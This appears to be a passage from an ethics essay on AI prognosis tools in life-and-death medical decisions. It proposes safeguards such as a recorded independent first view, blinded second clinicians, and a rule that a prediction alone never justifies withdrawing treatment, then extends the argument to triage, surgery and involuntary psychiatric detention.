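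The Pontifical Academy for Life warns that physicians may be "hypnotized" by technological results into delegating too much, and says they must always question AI recommendations from an outside perspective. But the experiment with AI-trained physicians showed that telling physicians to be careful offers limited protection.

A conscientious doctor will agree nearly every time with a machine that is nearly always right, so frequent agreement does not prove that her control is only nominal. The test is whether she would have reached the same conclusion without the machine. The World Medical Association wants hospitals to track AI recommendations against final decisions, which would show how often doctors agree with the AI but not why. If hospitals also recorded what the doctor thought beforehand, they could see how often the machine changed her mind, and in which direction. A doctor who moves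 from "continue" to "stop" in 30 of 100 cases after reading a score is strongly influenced by it.

An independent first view is therefore useful as a record, though there is little evidence that it improves decisions. A hurried doctor may not really form one, but the recommended 72-hour wait after a cardiac arrest leaves time to do so. The doctor could write down her estimate of the chance of recovery, the findings behind it and what the family has told her about the patient. Anyone who reviewed the case could then see if the entry was blank or careless.

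A second clinician helps only if her mistakes are at least partly independent of the first's. If two doctors would each accept a wrong prediction 30% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will accept it 9% of the time. If the second doctor reads the prediction and the first doctor's opinion before looking at the patient, the figure could stay close to 30%. She should therefore examine the patient and record her view before seeing either. Even then, the two doctors probably learned from the same textbooks and similar records, so their mistakes will still be somewhat related.

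Explaining the decision to the family also tests it. The doctor has to say, without relying on the score, why she expects no recovery and why stopping treatment fits what this patient cared about. If she can't, she has probably deferred to the score. Relatives can't check a reading of brain waves, but they can tell the doctor that the patient changed her mind about ventilators last year.

This safeguard has weaknesses too. A language model can write persuasive reasons for either choice, and a doctor could read them out. Furlan and colleagues also point out that clinicians often lack the training and time for end-of-life conversations. The researchers fear that software would shorten these conversations further. A 2017 Italian law treats the time a doctor spends communicating with a patient as time spent on care. A hospital that installs prediction software to save time is likely to cut the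 conversations that make the decision a human one.

### An asymmetric rule

The World Medical Association calls for additional safeguards in life-and-death decisions when nobody can fully explain a system's output, but doesn't say what they should be. One possible safeguard is a rule that a prediction may prompt doctors to reconsider any plan but may never by itself justify stopping treatment.

If doctors are about to withdraw treatment and the machine puts the patient's chances higher than they do, they must pause and look again. If it puts them lower, they may order another test, ask a colleague or speak to the family sooner. But before they stop treatment, somebody has to delete the prediction from the file and ask whether the remaining evidence and the patient's wishes would justify stopping. If not, treatment continues for now.

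The reason for the rule is that a doctor who continues treatment for another week out of false hope can still stop next week, while a mistaken decision to stop leaves no room for correction. The rule also makes it harder for people to use the machine as an excuse, because they must have reasons that don't depend on it. And it preserves some of the missing evidence, since a few patients whom the machine marks as hopeless will stay on treatment, and their outcomes will show whether it was right.

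This rule hurts patients for whom further treatment is itself a harm. The crude predictor in the example spared 267 people from treatment they didn't want, and ignoring such predictions would leave some of them on ventilators for longer, perhaps in pain. Under Singer's approach, that suffering would count in full. The rule limits what a machine's prediction can justify, and it should not be used as an excuse to ignore the patient. It is easier to defend if her clear refusal, in her own words, is still enough to stop treatment, whatever any software predicts.

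Doctors could also obey the rule while defeating its purpose. A physician who has read "98% chance of death" will remember it even after someone deletes the number from the file. She will look at an ambiguous scan differently, and may then cite the scan as independent evidence. The rule therefore needs the recorded first view, or a second clinician who hasn't seen the prediction, to have much effect.

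If a machine passed a test like the one with 370 patients several times, its prognosis would deserve at least as much weight as the brain-wave tests doctors already rely on, and excluding it would be difficult to justify on grounds of accuracy. The rule could then reasonably change from "never" to allowing the machine's prediction to settle the medical question. Under the values argument, a person would still have to decide what to do about that prediction, because even a certain prognosis of severe disability would not show that this woman would rather die.

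### Triage, surgery and involuntary treatment

These arguments do not apply equally well to all other grave decisions. In intensive-care triage, two patients may need the last bed, and continuing treatment for one means refusing it to the other. The asymmetric rule fails here because it would always favour whoever was already in the bed. The patients' own values can't settle the choice either, since both may want to live. Somebody has to choose a general principle, such as the greatest need or the best chance of survival. Once the public has openly chosen one, software has the advantage of applying it the same way to everybody.

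People must still set the principle and answer for it. Lazarus (2026) makes this point about donor organs in *AI in organ transplantation should assist, not decide*, arguing that algorithms can rank candidates quickly but the allocation should remain accountable to people. The argument from hidden errors also applies to triage. If the software ranks a patient last, she may die without the bed, and nobody will learn whether she would have survived with it.

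With high-risk surgery, the patient can usually decide for herself, so no one needs to guess her wishes. She may give the machine's estimate as much weight as she likes. She may even choose to do whatever the machine recommends, provided she understands what it has and hasn't taken into account. The World Medical Association would also let her refuse AI and ask for a purely human assessment where feasible. An asymmetric rule makes little sense here, because she may die from the operation or from going without it.

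Involuntary psychiatric treatment is closer to the case of the woman in the coma. Leo XIV names freedom alongside life, and the person who loses their freedom is awake and objecting, so the duty to give reasons is even stronger. Mistakes are also hidden here, because if a hospital detains a man when software predicts suicide, and he survives, the detention seems to have worked even though he might never have harmed himself. Releasing him can't restore the weeks he lost. An asymmetric rule would suit this decision. A prediction of danger could prompt a visit, an offer of help or a fresh assessment, and a prediction of safety could prompt an early review of his detention, but no score alone could justify detaining him.
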